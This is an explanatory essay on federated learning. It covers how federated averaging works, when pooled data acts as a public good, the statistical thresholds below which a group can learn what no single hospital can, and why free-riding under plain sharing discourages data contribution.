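# Why federated learning helps data holders who cannot learn alone, and how pooling changes their incentives

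## What federated learning is and when shared data is a public good

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinating server. The server merges the changes into a better shared model, and the cycle repeats. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and proposed that Google learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without uploading any of it. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in its "Hey Siri" voice detector, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). Hospitals, banks and drug companies had also become interested,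 for the somewhat different reason that many of them do not have enough data to learn alone.

Rare diseases make that reason easy to see. Collagen VI-related dystrophies are inherited muscle diseases, and one way to investigate them is to grow skin cells from the patient, stain the collagen and look at it under a microscope. Three kinds of mutation leave patterns so similar that specialists struggle to tell them apart by eye. A trained model might manage it, but training takes images, and images take patients. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had 300 images and University College London (UCL) had 31, from 90 patients in all. Brull, Aguti and colleagues (2025), in *Training Together, Diagnosing Better*, trained a model at each site separately and then one across both, without moving an image. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms,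 UCL alone reached 0.58, NIH alone 0.75 and the joint model 0.82. The test set held only 24 images, so the joint model's advantage over the NIH one comes to fewer than two extra correct answers; over the UCL one it is about six. (Some of the authors work for Sherpa.ai, whose platform ran the training.)

Data shortages are common. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a rare disease, there may be no single hospital that sees enough patients to build an accurate model. Even for cancer, which had more than two million new US cases in 2025, California sees the most cases of any state but only about a tenth of the national total. Copying everyone's records into one database would help, but it puts all the storage and computing costs and all the security risk in one place, and the legal agreements can take a very long time.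 Federated learning is meant to provide most of the benefit without copying the records.

### A round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. At the start of a round the server picks the participants and sends each of them the current model, which is in practice a long list of numbers called weights. Each participant adjusts the weights to fit its own data, usually by gradient descent: it works out which direction of change would reduce the error and moves every weight a little that way. The participants send their adjusted weights back. The server then averages them, counting each participant in proportion to its number of data points, and the average is the model it sends out in the next round. In symbols, if participant $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ data points and returns weights $w_k$, the new model is

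$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k .$$

For example, two hospitals might train a model with a single weight, $w$, which predicts that every patient will stay in hospital $w$ days. Hospital A has 30 patients who stayed 6 days on average, and hospital B has 10 who stayed 2. The server starts from $w = 0$, and each hospital's training step moves $w$ halfway towards the average of its own patients, so A returns 3 and B returns 1. The server weights these results by each hospital's share of the patients and computes 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. In the second round both hospitals start from 2.5, A returns 4.25, B returns 2.25, and the weighted average is 3.75. Over further rounds $w$ approaches 5, the average stay of all 40 patients, although neither hospital has seen the other's records.

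A single computer holding all 40 records and taking steps of the same size would also have passed through 2.5 and 3.75. McMahan and colleagues show that federated averaging is the same computation as gradient descent on the combined data when every participant joins every round and takes one gradient step over all its data. In practice, participants take many steps before reporting back, because sending models over a network is slow compared with computing locally. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, the extra local steps cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

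The exact equivalence no longer holds when data holders take many local steps, and averaging two good neural networks is not guaranteed to produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. Averaging the networks gave a bad model when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, the average had a clearly lower error on the full dataset than either network. This is why the server starts each round by sending everyone the same model.

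Hospital B might reasonably object to the result of the toy example, because its own patients stay two days and the shared model predicts five. Researchers call data heterogeneous when they differ between holders in this way, and who gains from joining depends a lot on how heterogeneous the data are. The definitions below mostly ignore this complication and assume that everyone's data come from the same source.

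### Alone, federated or central

Brull and colleagues describe a spectrum with a model that one site trains alone at the lower end and a model trained on one central database, the benchmark, at the upper end. Federated training aims for somewhere in between. They did not train the central model, so how close their own joint model came to it is unknown. Ellrott and colleagues are more cautious about federated training. Differences in equipment and record-keeping are hard to detect when each site's data stay on site. If each hospital has seen a complication only once or twice, nobody can gather those cases into a set large enough to learn from. Adding sites may then not improve the model at all. Even so, *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* (2026) reports that the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for using health records across borders, is testing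 a federated design.

Economic models of federated learning mostly ignore how it differs from central training. For example, *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) has participants send their data points to the server. This simplification is reasonable because a participant deciding how much to contribute cares about what it puts in and what model it gets out. Whether the raw data move matters mainly through its effect on cost and quality. "Pooling" here means learning from several participants' data together, whether or not the raw data move.

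### Institutions and devices

The type of participant matters more. Avent and colleagues distinguish a "cross-silo" setting, with typically 2 to 100 organisations that are nearly always online, from a "cross-device" setting, with up to ten billion phones or other devices. A server might select 50 to 5,000 phones for a training round, and at least 5% of them will probably drop out before finishing. Any given phone will probably take part only once in training a model.

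Ownership also differs. Tang and Wong (2021) explain in *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that with phones, the company that runs the server owns the finished model. Incentive schemes for that setting therefore generally have the company pay the device owners. With organisations, the server is usually a third party that only coordinates, and the participants own the model jointly. Nobody outside the group has a reason to pay for data, so any compensation for one hospital has to come from the others.

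A phone's owner also has little to decide. Training uses data already on the phone and runs while the phone is idle and charging, and the designers intend the owner not to notice. A hospital, by contrast, decides how many scans its radiologists will label and how much computing time to set aside, and it may be competing with the other members for patients. Most of the theory about incentives therefore concerns institutions.

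### When a shared model is a public good

Economists call data non-rival because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A million labelled images can train any number of models at once, whereas a kilogram of rice can be eaten only once. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give the example of software that helps doctors recognise skin cancer. If each hospital trains its own version on its own patients, most doctors get no benefit from most of the country's images. Every developer could use every image without any hospital losing its own.

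To be a public good, a non-rival good must also be non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it. National defence is the paradigm example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, because Sally cannot stop Bob from being defended and his safety takes nothing from hers. Non-rival goods that are excludable, such as subscription television channels, are called club goods. Data on a hospital's server are club goods too, because the hospital can encrypt them and refuse all requests. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may well hoard the data they collect, for fear that a competitor will use those data to displace them.

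Federations usually hand out their model by plain sharing, which gives every participant the model trained on all the data, whatever that participant contributed. Under this rule, the model is a public good among the members. Tang and Wong conclude more broadly that what organisations put into federated learning is a public good, like a radio broadcast, because the others cannot shut out an organisation that did no training. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Avent and colleagues note that in many practical cases only those who took part in the training would receive the final model, which makes it a club good with respect to outsiders. The server can also treat members differently. Karimireddy and colleagues observe that it can always train a weaker model on part of the data, or add noise to a good one, and give that to a member who contributed little. Members could therefore agree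 to a rule other than plain sharing.

### Costs, free-riding and equilibrium

Four terms from economics recur throughout the literature. The example of two households sharing a snow-covered private lane illustrates all four.

*Contribution cost* is what a participant gives up to contribute, such as the hours a household spends shovelling. Karimireddy and colleagues treat it as a fixed amount $c$ per data point, so the total for $m$ points is $cm$. This amount can represent the work of collecting the data (a person driving a test car), staff time spent labelling, or the risk of exposing a private record. Tang and Wong count computing and network traffic instead. Keeping raw data with the participant reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it. For some simple text models, the update from a phone reveals exactly which words its owner typed.

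*Free-riding* means using the shared model while contributing less than one would if the model depended on one's own contribution. Karimireddy and colleagues imagine a government that orders makers of self-driving cars to share their driving data, hoping to create a larger pool for everyone. Each maker may then send out fewer test cars because it can count on the others' data. Sharing is plainly the best use of the data that already exists, but the order may lead makers to collect less new data.

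A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two households share a snow-covered lane, and a clear lane is worth three hours' work to each. If clearing it takes two hours, one household shovelling while the other sleeps is an equilibrium, since the shoveller would rather do the work than stay snowed in and the sleeper has no reason to get up. If heavier snow makes the job take four hours, neither household would do it alone, so both staying indoors is an equilibrium. Each doing two hours is also an equilibrium, because if either stopped, both would be stuck. Hospitals that each have too few cases to learn alone are in the same position as the households in heavier snow.

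*Individual rationality* is the condition that no participant does worse by joining than by working alone. Karimireddy and colleagues formalize this by comparing the model a participant receives with the one it could have trained by itself on the same data. Under plain sharing, when everyone's data comes from the same source, the condition always holds because the pool contains all of the participant's data and perhaps more. Getting hospitals to join may therefore be easier than getting them to contribute data, since the condition can hold for every member even when hardly any of them contribute.

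That comparison leaves out competition. *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, 2026) describes three for-profit healthcare companies that each hold too few retinal images, from too narrow a range of patients, to build a good detector for diabetic eye disease. They would like to build one together, but they sell to overlapping groups of customers, and any image one company adds improves the other two companies' products. Although the images are non-rival, the companies compete for customers, so one may hold back even when taking part would improve its own model.

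### Two questions

Whether federated learning can remedy scarce data depends on two separate questions. The first is when pooling lets a group solve a problem that no participant can solve alone. The second is whether, in those cases, self-interested participants will supply the data.

Statistical theory bears on the first question. It relates a model's value to the number of examples used to train it, including the number below which the model has no value, but it does so for idealised data. The second question is one for game theory, which can be used to predict what self-interested participants would do under plain sharing and whether another rule would draw more data from them. Those predictions depend heavily on the assumptions about costs and motives. Experiments on benchmark datasets can measure the gain from pooling cleanly, because the researcher holds all the data and can train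 the central model for comparison. However, the participants in these experiments are only portions of a dataset, and a program makes any choices for them. Working federations have real participants with real costs, but studying them introduces selection bias, because federations that never formed produce no accuracy figures. Researchers have to use laboratory games, interviews and surveys to find out why a hospital's managers refused to take part, or whether people really do hold back when they could free-ride.

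## Statistical theory of how pooling makes an unsolvable problem solvable

A hospital that trains a model to read scans is in effect searching a huge set of candidate rules for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on scans it has already labelled. That rule may fit those scans by chance and do worse on new ones. The risk is greater when the hospital has few scans or the set of rules is rich, and pooling can reduce it by letting the model learn from more scans.

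### Why error falls with the square root of the data

If a million worthless rules each label scans by tossing a coin, the luckiest will get about 74% right on 100 scans and may pass for a useful model. On 400 scans the luckiest will get about 62% right, and on 10,000 scans about 52%. Quadrupling the number of scans halves the luckiest rule's margin above 50%, because chance fluctuations in an average shrink with the square root of the number of cases. Testing more rules increases that margin, because there are more chances for one to score well by luck.

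Training a real model usually means choosing among infinitely many rules, so theorists need another measure of richness. The usual one is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules such as "ill if the blood marker is above some cut-off" have VC dimension 1. Any single patient can be labelled ill or healthy by moving the cut-off, but no cut-off labels the patient with the lower reading ill and the one with the higher reading healthy. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions.

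If a task has difficulty $k$, measured by the richness of the rules it needs, and there are $m$ data points, chance can distort a rule's apparent accuracy by roughly $\sqrt{k/m}$. The chosen rule may look better than it is by that much, and the best rule may look worse by the same amount, so the trained model can fall short of the best rule by about $2\sqrt{k/m}$.

Learning is faster when one of the candidate rules is perfect. In general, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension. This is the square-root law solved for the number of examples. With a perfect rule among the candidates, about $d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough, so ten times the data cuts the error tenfold. Medical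 imaging is probably one of the slower cases. A detailed scan may settle whether an abnormality is present, but the true rule linking scans to diagnoses can be too complex for the network the hospital has chosen. When no candidate rule is perfect, error-free labels still give the faster rate for some sets of rules, but not for sets in which two rules can disagree on an unlimited number of cases.

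### The accuracy curve

Karimireddy and colleagues use the square-root law to describe what a participant gets for its data. Their accuracy curve is

$$a(m) = \max\left(0,\; A - 2\sqrt{k/m}\right),$$

where $A$ is the best attainable accuracy, which a participant would approach with unlimited data. The maximum sets the model's value to zero wherever the formula would turn negative. A participant that pays $c$ for each data point then has the utility

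$$u(m) = a(m) - cm.$$

The model subtracts a cost from an accuracy, so the two must share a unit. It therefore treats each extra point of accuracy as worth the same amount.

Suppose $A = 1$, $k = 100$ and $c = 0.00064$. If a perfect model is worth $1 million to a hospital, each labelled scan costs $640.

### Three thresholds

With too little data the model is worthless, however cheap the data are. Setting $A - 2\sqrt{k/m}$ to zero and solving for $m$ gives

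$$m = \frac{4k}{A^2},$$

which is the minimum viable dataset. In the example it is 400 scans. A hospital that will only ever see 100 patients with a rare disease is below this statistical threshold, and no budget will lift it over. Four such hospitals reach 400 scans together and still have nothing. Five have a model worth 0.11, and eight have one worth 0.29.

Other hospitals could get enough data but would lose money by doing so. To find this economic threshold, suppose that $m$ is large enough for the model to have some value. The slope of the utility is then $\sqrt{k}\,m^{-3/2} - c$. It reaches zero, and the utility its peak, at

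$$m^* = \left(\frac{k}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

At this point $\sqrt{k/m^*}$ and $cm^*$ both equal $(ck)^{1/3}$, so the utility is

$$u(m^*) = A - 3(ck)^{1/3}.$$

A participant working alone compares this with the zero it gets by doing nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if $3(ck)^{1/3} \le A$, or

$$c \le \frac{A^3}{27k}.$$

The solo optimum, the amount of data a participant would collect alone, is therefore $m^*$ when the cost is below this limit and zero when it is above.

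In the example, each scan costs 0.00064, which is above the limit of about 0.00037. The hospital's best attempt would be to collect 625 scans, which would cost 0.4 and produce a model worth 0.2. Collecting fewer would lose more in accuracy than it saved, and collecting more would cost more than the added accuracy was worth. So nobody tries, even though 625 scans would be well over the statistical threshold.

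As the cost per point falls to the break-even level, the optimal dataset for a holder working alone also jumps from zero to $9k/A^2$ points, which give an accuracy of $A/3$. It keeps growing as the cost falls further. A hospital facing this task alone will therefore collect either no scans or at least 900, even though a model becomes viable at 400.

Karimireddy and colleagues print the two limits as $4A^2/k$ and $A^3/3k$, which do not follow from their utility function. As of January 2026, the preprint had not been revised since its original version of July 2022. Anyone who uses the printed formulas would wrongly conclude that harder tasks need less data and that the hospital in the example would choose to work alone. The error does not affect the paper's general theorems, which cover any curve that starts flat and then rises ever more slowly.

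The last threshold comes from outside the utility function. A regulator may refuse to license a model below some accuracy $s$, or a hospital's doctors may consider it unsafe to use. Reaching $s$ takes

$$m = \frac{4k}{(A - s)^2}$$

data points. For $s = 0.8$ this is 10,000 scans in the example, 25 times the minimum viable dataset, and for $s = 0.9$ it is 40,000. If $s$ is equal to $A$ or higher, no amount of data will do. A requirement below $A/3$ changes nothing, because nobody who found the task worth attempting would have stopped there anyway.

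The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A grant that paid half the cost of labelling would lower the example hospital's cost to 0.00032, enough for the hospital to meet the economic threshold. The same grant would not help a hospital that had no more patients to supply data. A stricter licensing rule can suddenly make a problem unsolvable alone, even if the data and their price stay the same.

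### What a group can do if it acts as one

Now let $n$ identical hospitals make a single joint decision. They collect $M$ scans in total, split the bill equally, and all use the resulting model. Each of them gets

$$a(M) - \frac{c}{n}M.$$

This is the solo utility with $c/n$ in place of $c$, so the group behaves like one hospital that buys its data at an $n$th of the price. The same derivation gives its best total, $M = (kn^2/c^2)^{1/3}$, and the attempt is worthwhile if $c/n \le A^3/27k$. The least number of participants is therefore

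$$n \ge \frac{27ck}{A^3}.$$

In the example the right-hand side is 1.73, so two hospitals are enough. They barely gain from it, though, and larger groups do much better:

| Hospitals | Scans in total | Scans each | Value to each | Cost to each | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 625 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 992 | 496 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 313 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
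| 64 | 10,000 | 156 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 512 | 40,000 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The first row is the attempt that a lone hospital would reject. Eight hospitals collect 2,500 scans for $1.6 million, more than any of them would pay for even a perfect model. But each pays only $200,000 and gets a model worth $600,000 to it. A scan still costs $640 to label, but all eight hospitals can use it because data are non-rival. Each hospital's 313 scans would have been worthless alone, because 313 is below the minimum of 400.

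An external requirement raises the number of participants needed. If the model must reach accuracy $s$, and $s$ is at least $A/3$, the group breaks even at

$$n = \frac{4ck}{s(A-s)^2}.$$

With $s = 0.8$, this comes to eight hospitals instead of two. They would have to collect 10,000 scans, which would cost each hospital 0.8. The model would also be worth 0.8 to each, so they would gain nothing. Sixty-four hospitals would choose to collect 10,000 scans without any regulator.

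All this is what a coordinated group could achieve; eight self-interested hospitals under plain sharing may collect nothing.

### Collaborative PAC learning

Hospitals see different patients, so a model that works well on average may fail at one of them. The curve doesn't account for this because it is based on the assumption that every scan is equally useful to every hospital. In *Collaborative PAC Learning*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) calculated how much data a group needs when each participant must get a good model for its own cases. Below, $k$ is the number of participants, each with its own task, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of difficulty.

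PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A learner that meets the standard has, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The "probably" allows for an unlucky sample and the "approximately" for a model that is good but not perfect. In the collaborative version, participant $i$ draws cases from its own distribution $D_i$ and receives a model $f_i$, and the guarantee has to hold for everybody at once:

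$$\Pr\left[\text{error of } f_i \text{ on } D_i \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Blum and colleagues assume that one unknown rule labels every participant's cases correctly. Hospitals, for example, may see different mixes of patients, but the same scan must have the same correct label at every hospital.

Under this assumption, differences between participants can help. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives the example of participants that each see mostly one kind of case, with the kind differing between participants. Suppose that 98% of one clinic's patients have condition A and 2% have condition B, while another clinic has the reverse. Each clinic needs to recognise both conditions. Alone, a clinic would have to see 50 patients on average to find one with its rarer condition, but the other clinic's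 first patient would probably have it.

Collecting enough data from each of $k$ participants to learn its task separately takes $k$ times the data of one task. Blum and colleagues found that the multiplier can be closer to $\log k$. Their algorithm uses the fact that a model that is good on average must be good for at least half of the participants.

Suppose 64 hospitals each want an error of at most 10%. The server draws a sample evenly from all of them, large enough to learn one task to an error of 2.5%, and finds a rule that fits it. The rule's average error over the 64 hospitals is then at most 2.5%, so its error can exceed 5% at no more than half of them, or the average would be higher. Nobody yet knows which half, so each hospital tests the rule on fresh cases of its own and accepts it if it gets at most 7.5% wrong. The margins on either side of 7.5% allow for luck in the test. Hospitals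 that accept the rule keep it and drop out. The server repeats the procedure with the others, of which there are at most 32, then at most 16, and after six rounds every hospital has a rule that works on its own patients.

With 64 hospitals, there are six rounds, because six is the base-2 logarithm of 64. Each round needs a pooled sample, whose size depends on the difficulty of one task and not on the number of hospitals, plus a test at every remaining hospital. Each test needs relatively little data, since checking a given rule takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ cases, while finding one takes $d/\varepsilon$. As long as the number of hospitals, $k$, is not much larger than $d$, the total is about $\log k$ times the data for a single task.

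The data needed must grow somewhat with $k$. Blum and colleagues construct a case in which each hospital may have a rare type of patient that no other hospital sees, so other hospitals' data don't help with that type. The more hospitals there are, the more likely at least one is to draw an unlucky sample. Keeping the overall chance of failure at $\delta$ requires each hospital's chance to be about $\delta/k$, which multiplies the data needed by roughly $\log k$.

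If all the hospitals must use the same model, the task is harder, because a rule found in a late round may fail at a hospital that dropped out early. The 2017 solution was a majority vote over many rules, with a sample overhead of $\log^2 k$. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) reduced this overhead to $\log k$ as well.

The constants make the guaranteed saving smaller than it first appears. Learning to an error of 2.5% takes about four times as much data as learning to 10%, so the six rounds use about 24 tasks' worth of data, which is still far below 64. With 16 hospitals, however, four rounds use about 16 tasks' worth, so the guarantee provides no saving. Many federations of institutions are no larger than that.

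The theorem also limits only the total amount of data, not how much each hospital supplies. If a single hospital is left in the last round, it has to provide that round's whole sample, which is more than it would have needed to learn alone. No algorithm can remove this problem entirely, because a hospital whose patients resemble nobody else's gets no help from the others' data. The group may therefore have enough data in total while that hospital still can't supply what it needs. Procaccia and colleagues point out that Blum and colleagues also assume that data holders will take part.

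### Noisy labels

Assuming a perfect rule is a strong assumption, because doctors disagree and clerks make mistakes. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) drops it. The paper compares the model's error at the worst-served participant with the lowest worst-case error that any single rule could achieve. Ignoring logarithmic factors, getting within $\varepsilon$ of that benchmark takes $(d + k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, compared with $(d + k)/\varepsilon$ when a perfect rule exists. In both cases, each extra participant adds to the number of examples needed rather than multiplying it.

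To achieve this saving, the server has to decide whose data to draw next as it goes along, because it cannot know in advance which participants will be hard to satisfy. The finished model also has to be randomised, picking one of several rules by chance for each prediction. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the participants insist on a single fixed rule from the original set, the worst case takes $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and the saving disappears. A hospital might well insist on a fixed rule, if only because a randomised model could give the same scan different diagnoses on different days.

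Between perfect labels and no assumption at all lies the realistic case, in which a correct rule exists but some fraction of the labels are wrong. One might expect the cost of pooling to lie in between too. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, proved that it can be worse than that. For a single participant, moderate noise does little harm, and about $d/\varepsilon$ examples still suffice. With $k$ participants and a quarter of the labels wrong, the requirement is at least on the order of

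$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + k \cdot \min\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}, \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Wrong labels limit how much pooling can save because they make a rule harder to test. With clean labels, any mistake on a test case counts against the rule. With a quarter of the labels wrong, even the correct rule appears to err 25% of the time, so a hospital that wants to rule out an extra 1% has to tell 25% from 26%, which takes on the order of 10,000 cases. Learning alone takes about $100d$ cases, so if $d$ is below 100, each hospital might as well learn by itself. If $d$ is 1,000, learning alone takes about 100,000 cases and testing takes a tenth of that, so pooling can reduce the number of cases each hospital needs by at most a factor of about ten, however many hospitals join. By this theory, pooling across different populations helps most with complicated models and helps less as the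 required precision rises.

The halving algorithm also gathers raw cases in one place, which federated learning exists to avoid. In *Communication-Aware Collaborative Learning*, Blum, Heinecke and Reyzin (2020) replaced the central training step with a form of boosting, which combines many weak rules into a strong one. This reduces the number of cases participants transmit from about $\log(k)\,d/\varepsilon$ to $\log(k)\,d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while the total data requirement stays about the same. Participants still transmit some raw cases, so the method is closer to federated learning but not fully federated.

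### Diminishing returns

Once a group is over the threshold, each additional member matters less. In the running example, growing from two hospitals to eight raises each hospital's net gain by 0.35, while growing from 64 to 512 raises it by 0.15. Halving the model's remaining shortfall always requires four times the data, which takes eight times the participants because each one collects less as the group grows.

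If the participants' ideal models differ, adding members can do harm. *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) compares federated averaging with purely local training for a class of smooth loss functions that does not include those of neural networks. With $N$ data points spread evenly over $m$ participants, local training has an error of about $m/N$, and federated averaging has one of about $1/N + R^2$, where $R^2$ measures how far the participants' ideal models lie from a common one. According to the paper, one of the two is always about as good as any method can be. Participants can choose between them without knowing $R^2$ by running both and keeping whichever tests better.

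Ten participants with 1,000 points between them would have errors of about 0.01 alone and $0.001 + R^2$ together, so pooling reduces their error as long as $R^2$ is below 0.009. With 100,000 points between them, the limit drops to 0.00009. The less data participants have, the more they can differ from their partners and still gain from pooling. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) reaches a compatible result by a different method, finding that a participant with little data can gain a lot from the common model when the differences are moderate.

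### Is a poor model really worth nothing?

The statistical threshold depends on the flat start of the accuracy curve, which is the part with the weakest support. The square-root law is an upper limit on how far a model can fall short. Below $4k/A^2$ data points it guarantees nothing, but the model may still be useful. For example, the muscle-disease model that University College London trained alone was poor but scored well above zero.

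Suppose instead that value rises smoothly from the first scan, along the curve $m/(m + 1000)$. At 2,500 scans this gives 0.71, not far from the 0.6 of the original curve. At the same cost of 0.00064 per scan, a lone hospital would now collect 250 scans, worth 0.2 at a total cost of 0.16, and would not need anybody else. A faster learning rate has a similar effect. If the shortfall were $k/m$ instead of $2\sqrt{k/m}$, the hospital would collect about 395 scans alone, for a net gain of 0.49. There can still be an economic threshold without the flat start, because on the smooth curve nobody would begin alone if a scan cost 0.001 or more. But there would be no minimum viable dataset, and a group could start small and grow.

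Most measured learning curves look smooth. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained 28 kinds of model on growing portions of 265 datasets and checked whether the error always fell, and at a slowing rate. About 14% of the curves broke one of these rules by a statistically significant margin. A flat start followed by improvement would count as a violation, so clear flat starts cannot be common in this collection. The violation rate was 1.5% for decision trees but 28% for simple neural networks. A few datasets showed sudden improvements once the training portion reached a certain size, apparently the first documented outside theory.

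This is decent but not conclusive evidence against a universal statistical threshold. The smallest training sets had 16 examples, so the collection cannot show what happens below that. Yan and colleagues also used tabular data rather than images, and their test assumes that a curve is well-behaved unless the evidence against it is strong. More importantly, they measured error rates, not whether a hospital could use the model. If a hospital needs an error rate of 10%, a model that improves steadily from 45% to 15% is still unusable.

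Procaccia and colleagues defend an even starker payoff, in which a participant gets one unit if its model meets an accuracy target and zero otherwise. They show that under certain conditions this payoff can stand in for a smooth utility with diminishing returns, if the target is set where further accuracy stops being worth the data it requires. This explains why a participant would stop collecting data at some point, but not why it would never start, and their model assumes that every participant could collect enough data to reach its target alone. For problems that nobody can solve alone, the assumption that low accuracy is worth nothing has to be justified by how the model is used, such as a licensing rule or a doctor's refusal to rely on an inaccurate model, or by thresholds observed in fields like genetics and medicine.

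## Equilibrium theory when everyone receives the same model

In the running example, eight hospitals that each collect 313 scans gain 0.40 each, or $400,000. If one of them sends nothing, the server trains on about 2,190 scans instead of 2,500, and the model's value to each hospital drops from 0.60 to 0.57. The hospital that sent nothing loses about $28,000 from the less valuable model but saves $200,000 in labelling. The other seven have the same incentive, so the coordinated plan is not a Nash equilibrium under plain sharing.

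To find out what is, Karimireddy and colleagues treat contributing as a game. Each participant $i$ chooses how many data points $m_i$ to supply at a cost of $c_i$ each, knowing that everyone will receive the model trained on the total, $M = \sum_j m_j$. Its utility is

$$u_i = a(M) - c_i m_i .$$

Everyone's data raise the first term, but each participant's cost depends only on its own data. The formula treats data as interchangeable, so one hospital's scan is worth as much to everybody as another's. Procaccia and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most federations. Subtracting a cost from a payoff is still the usual starting point. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) also starts there, but it lets payoffs differ between participants and limits how much data each can supply.

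### Only the cheapest contributor pays

One more scan raises the model's value to each hospital by $a'(M)$, the slope of the accuracy curve at the current total. A hospital will collect more if another scan costs it less than that, and a contributor will cut back if its scans cost more. In equilibrium, another scan must therefore cost every contributor $a'(M)$, and it can't cost any hospital less. If each hospital's cost per scan is constant, only those with the lowest cost contribute.

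Karimireddy and colleagues call this "catastrophic free-riding". According to their theorem, the participant with the lowest cost collects as much data as it would alone, and the others collect none. Each carmaker ordered to share its driving data would then end up with a model trained on about as much data as before.

The result is old in economics. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, derives it for people whose efforts add up to keep a computer system running, and describes it as well known. In his version, participants can value the system's reliability differently, and the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if someone else could do it at a lower cost. Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentives in Federated Learning*, give a small example with two participants whose data cost 5 and 4 per unit. The second supplies half a unit and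 the first supplies nothing, so the free-rider gets a utility of 6 and the contributor gets 4.

The proof by Karimireddy and colleagues has two cases. In the first, the participant with the lowest cost per data point would collect data even if it were alone. It does so until the benefit of one more point equals its cost. The others benefit from this data for free, and their own data would cost at least as much to collect, so none of them gains by adding any.

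In the second case, no participant would attempt the task alone. Data from others might make contributing worthwhile for the participant with the lowest cost. But that participant would then collect data until another point was no longer worth its cost, and at that total, participants with higher costs have no reason to collect any. The lowest-cost participant would therefore be the only contributor, and without data from others, it has no reason to contribute either. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a problem too costly for any one participant stays unsolved under plain sharing, which "defeats one of the main motivations of federated learning".

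### Where the proof fails

The argument is sound if one participant has a strictly lower cost than the rest. That participant would have to supply everything, and the solo calculation has already shown that it would rather supply nothing. But the proof is meant to cover cases where the other participants' costs are higher *or equal*, and if they are equal, the last step does not follow. A participant with the same cost has no reason to add to the total or to withdraw what it already supplies. Varian calls equal ratios a "degenerate case" in which the result does not hold.

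If eight hospitals each pay $640 per scan, one more scan adds exactly as much value as it costs when the total is 625. Suppose each hospital contributes an eighth of that, about 78 scans. The model is worth 0.20 to each hospital, which pays 0.05 and so gains 0.15. A hospital that stopped contributing would pay nothing, but the total would fall to 547 scans and the model would be worth only 0.145, slightly less than its current gain. A hospital that contributed more would also lose, because the extra scans would cost more than they added. Equal contributions are therefore an equilibrium, even though no hospital would attempt the task alone.

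Other ways of dividing the 625 scans are also equilibria, as long as no hospital supplies more than half. For example, three hospitals might each collect about 208 scans and gain 0.07, while the other five each collect none and gain 0.20.

None of these outcomes comes close to the 0.40 each that the eight hospitals would gain by acting as one. Under plain sharing, the total stays at 625 however many hospitals join, because the condition $a'(M) = c$ does not depend on how many there are. Sixty-four hospitals would each pay a smaller share of the same $400,000 bill but get the same mediocre model. Varian finds the same pattern for identical participants, where total effort stays constant as the group grows while the best total rises.

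Karimireddy and colleagues assume equal costs when they simulate tasks that nobody would attempt alone, and they state that plain sharing would produce no data. This is correct at their default settings, but for a different reason. At a cost of 0.1 per data point, ten points cost as much as a perfect model is worth, so even participants with equal costs contribute nothing.

### Critical mass

Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium for the eight hospitals, since no hospital wants to be the only contributor. To find out how much the others must promise before a hospital joins in, let $S$ be their total. If $S$ is below the minimum viable dataset of 400 scans, the hospital can either contribute nothing and get nothing, or top the total up to $m^*$, the 625 scans of the best solo attempt. Topping up gives it

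$$a(m^*) - c(m^* - S) = A - 3(ck)^{1/3} + cS .$$

This is at least zero when

$$S \ge \frac{3(ck)^{1/3} - A}{c} .$$

In the example, the critical mass is 0.2/0.00064 = 312.5 scans. The numerator, 0.2, is what a hospital would lose by attempting the task alone, so the others' scans must save it at least that much. As $S$ passes 312.5, the hospital's best choice jumps from no scans to 312.

A hospital that offers only its equal share of 78 scans needs more of the others to contribute. If four others offer the same share, the total is 391 scans and the model is still worthless, so the hospital loses its $50,000 unless at least five of the other seven contribute.

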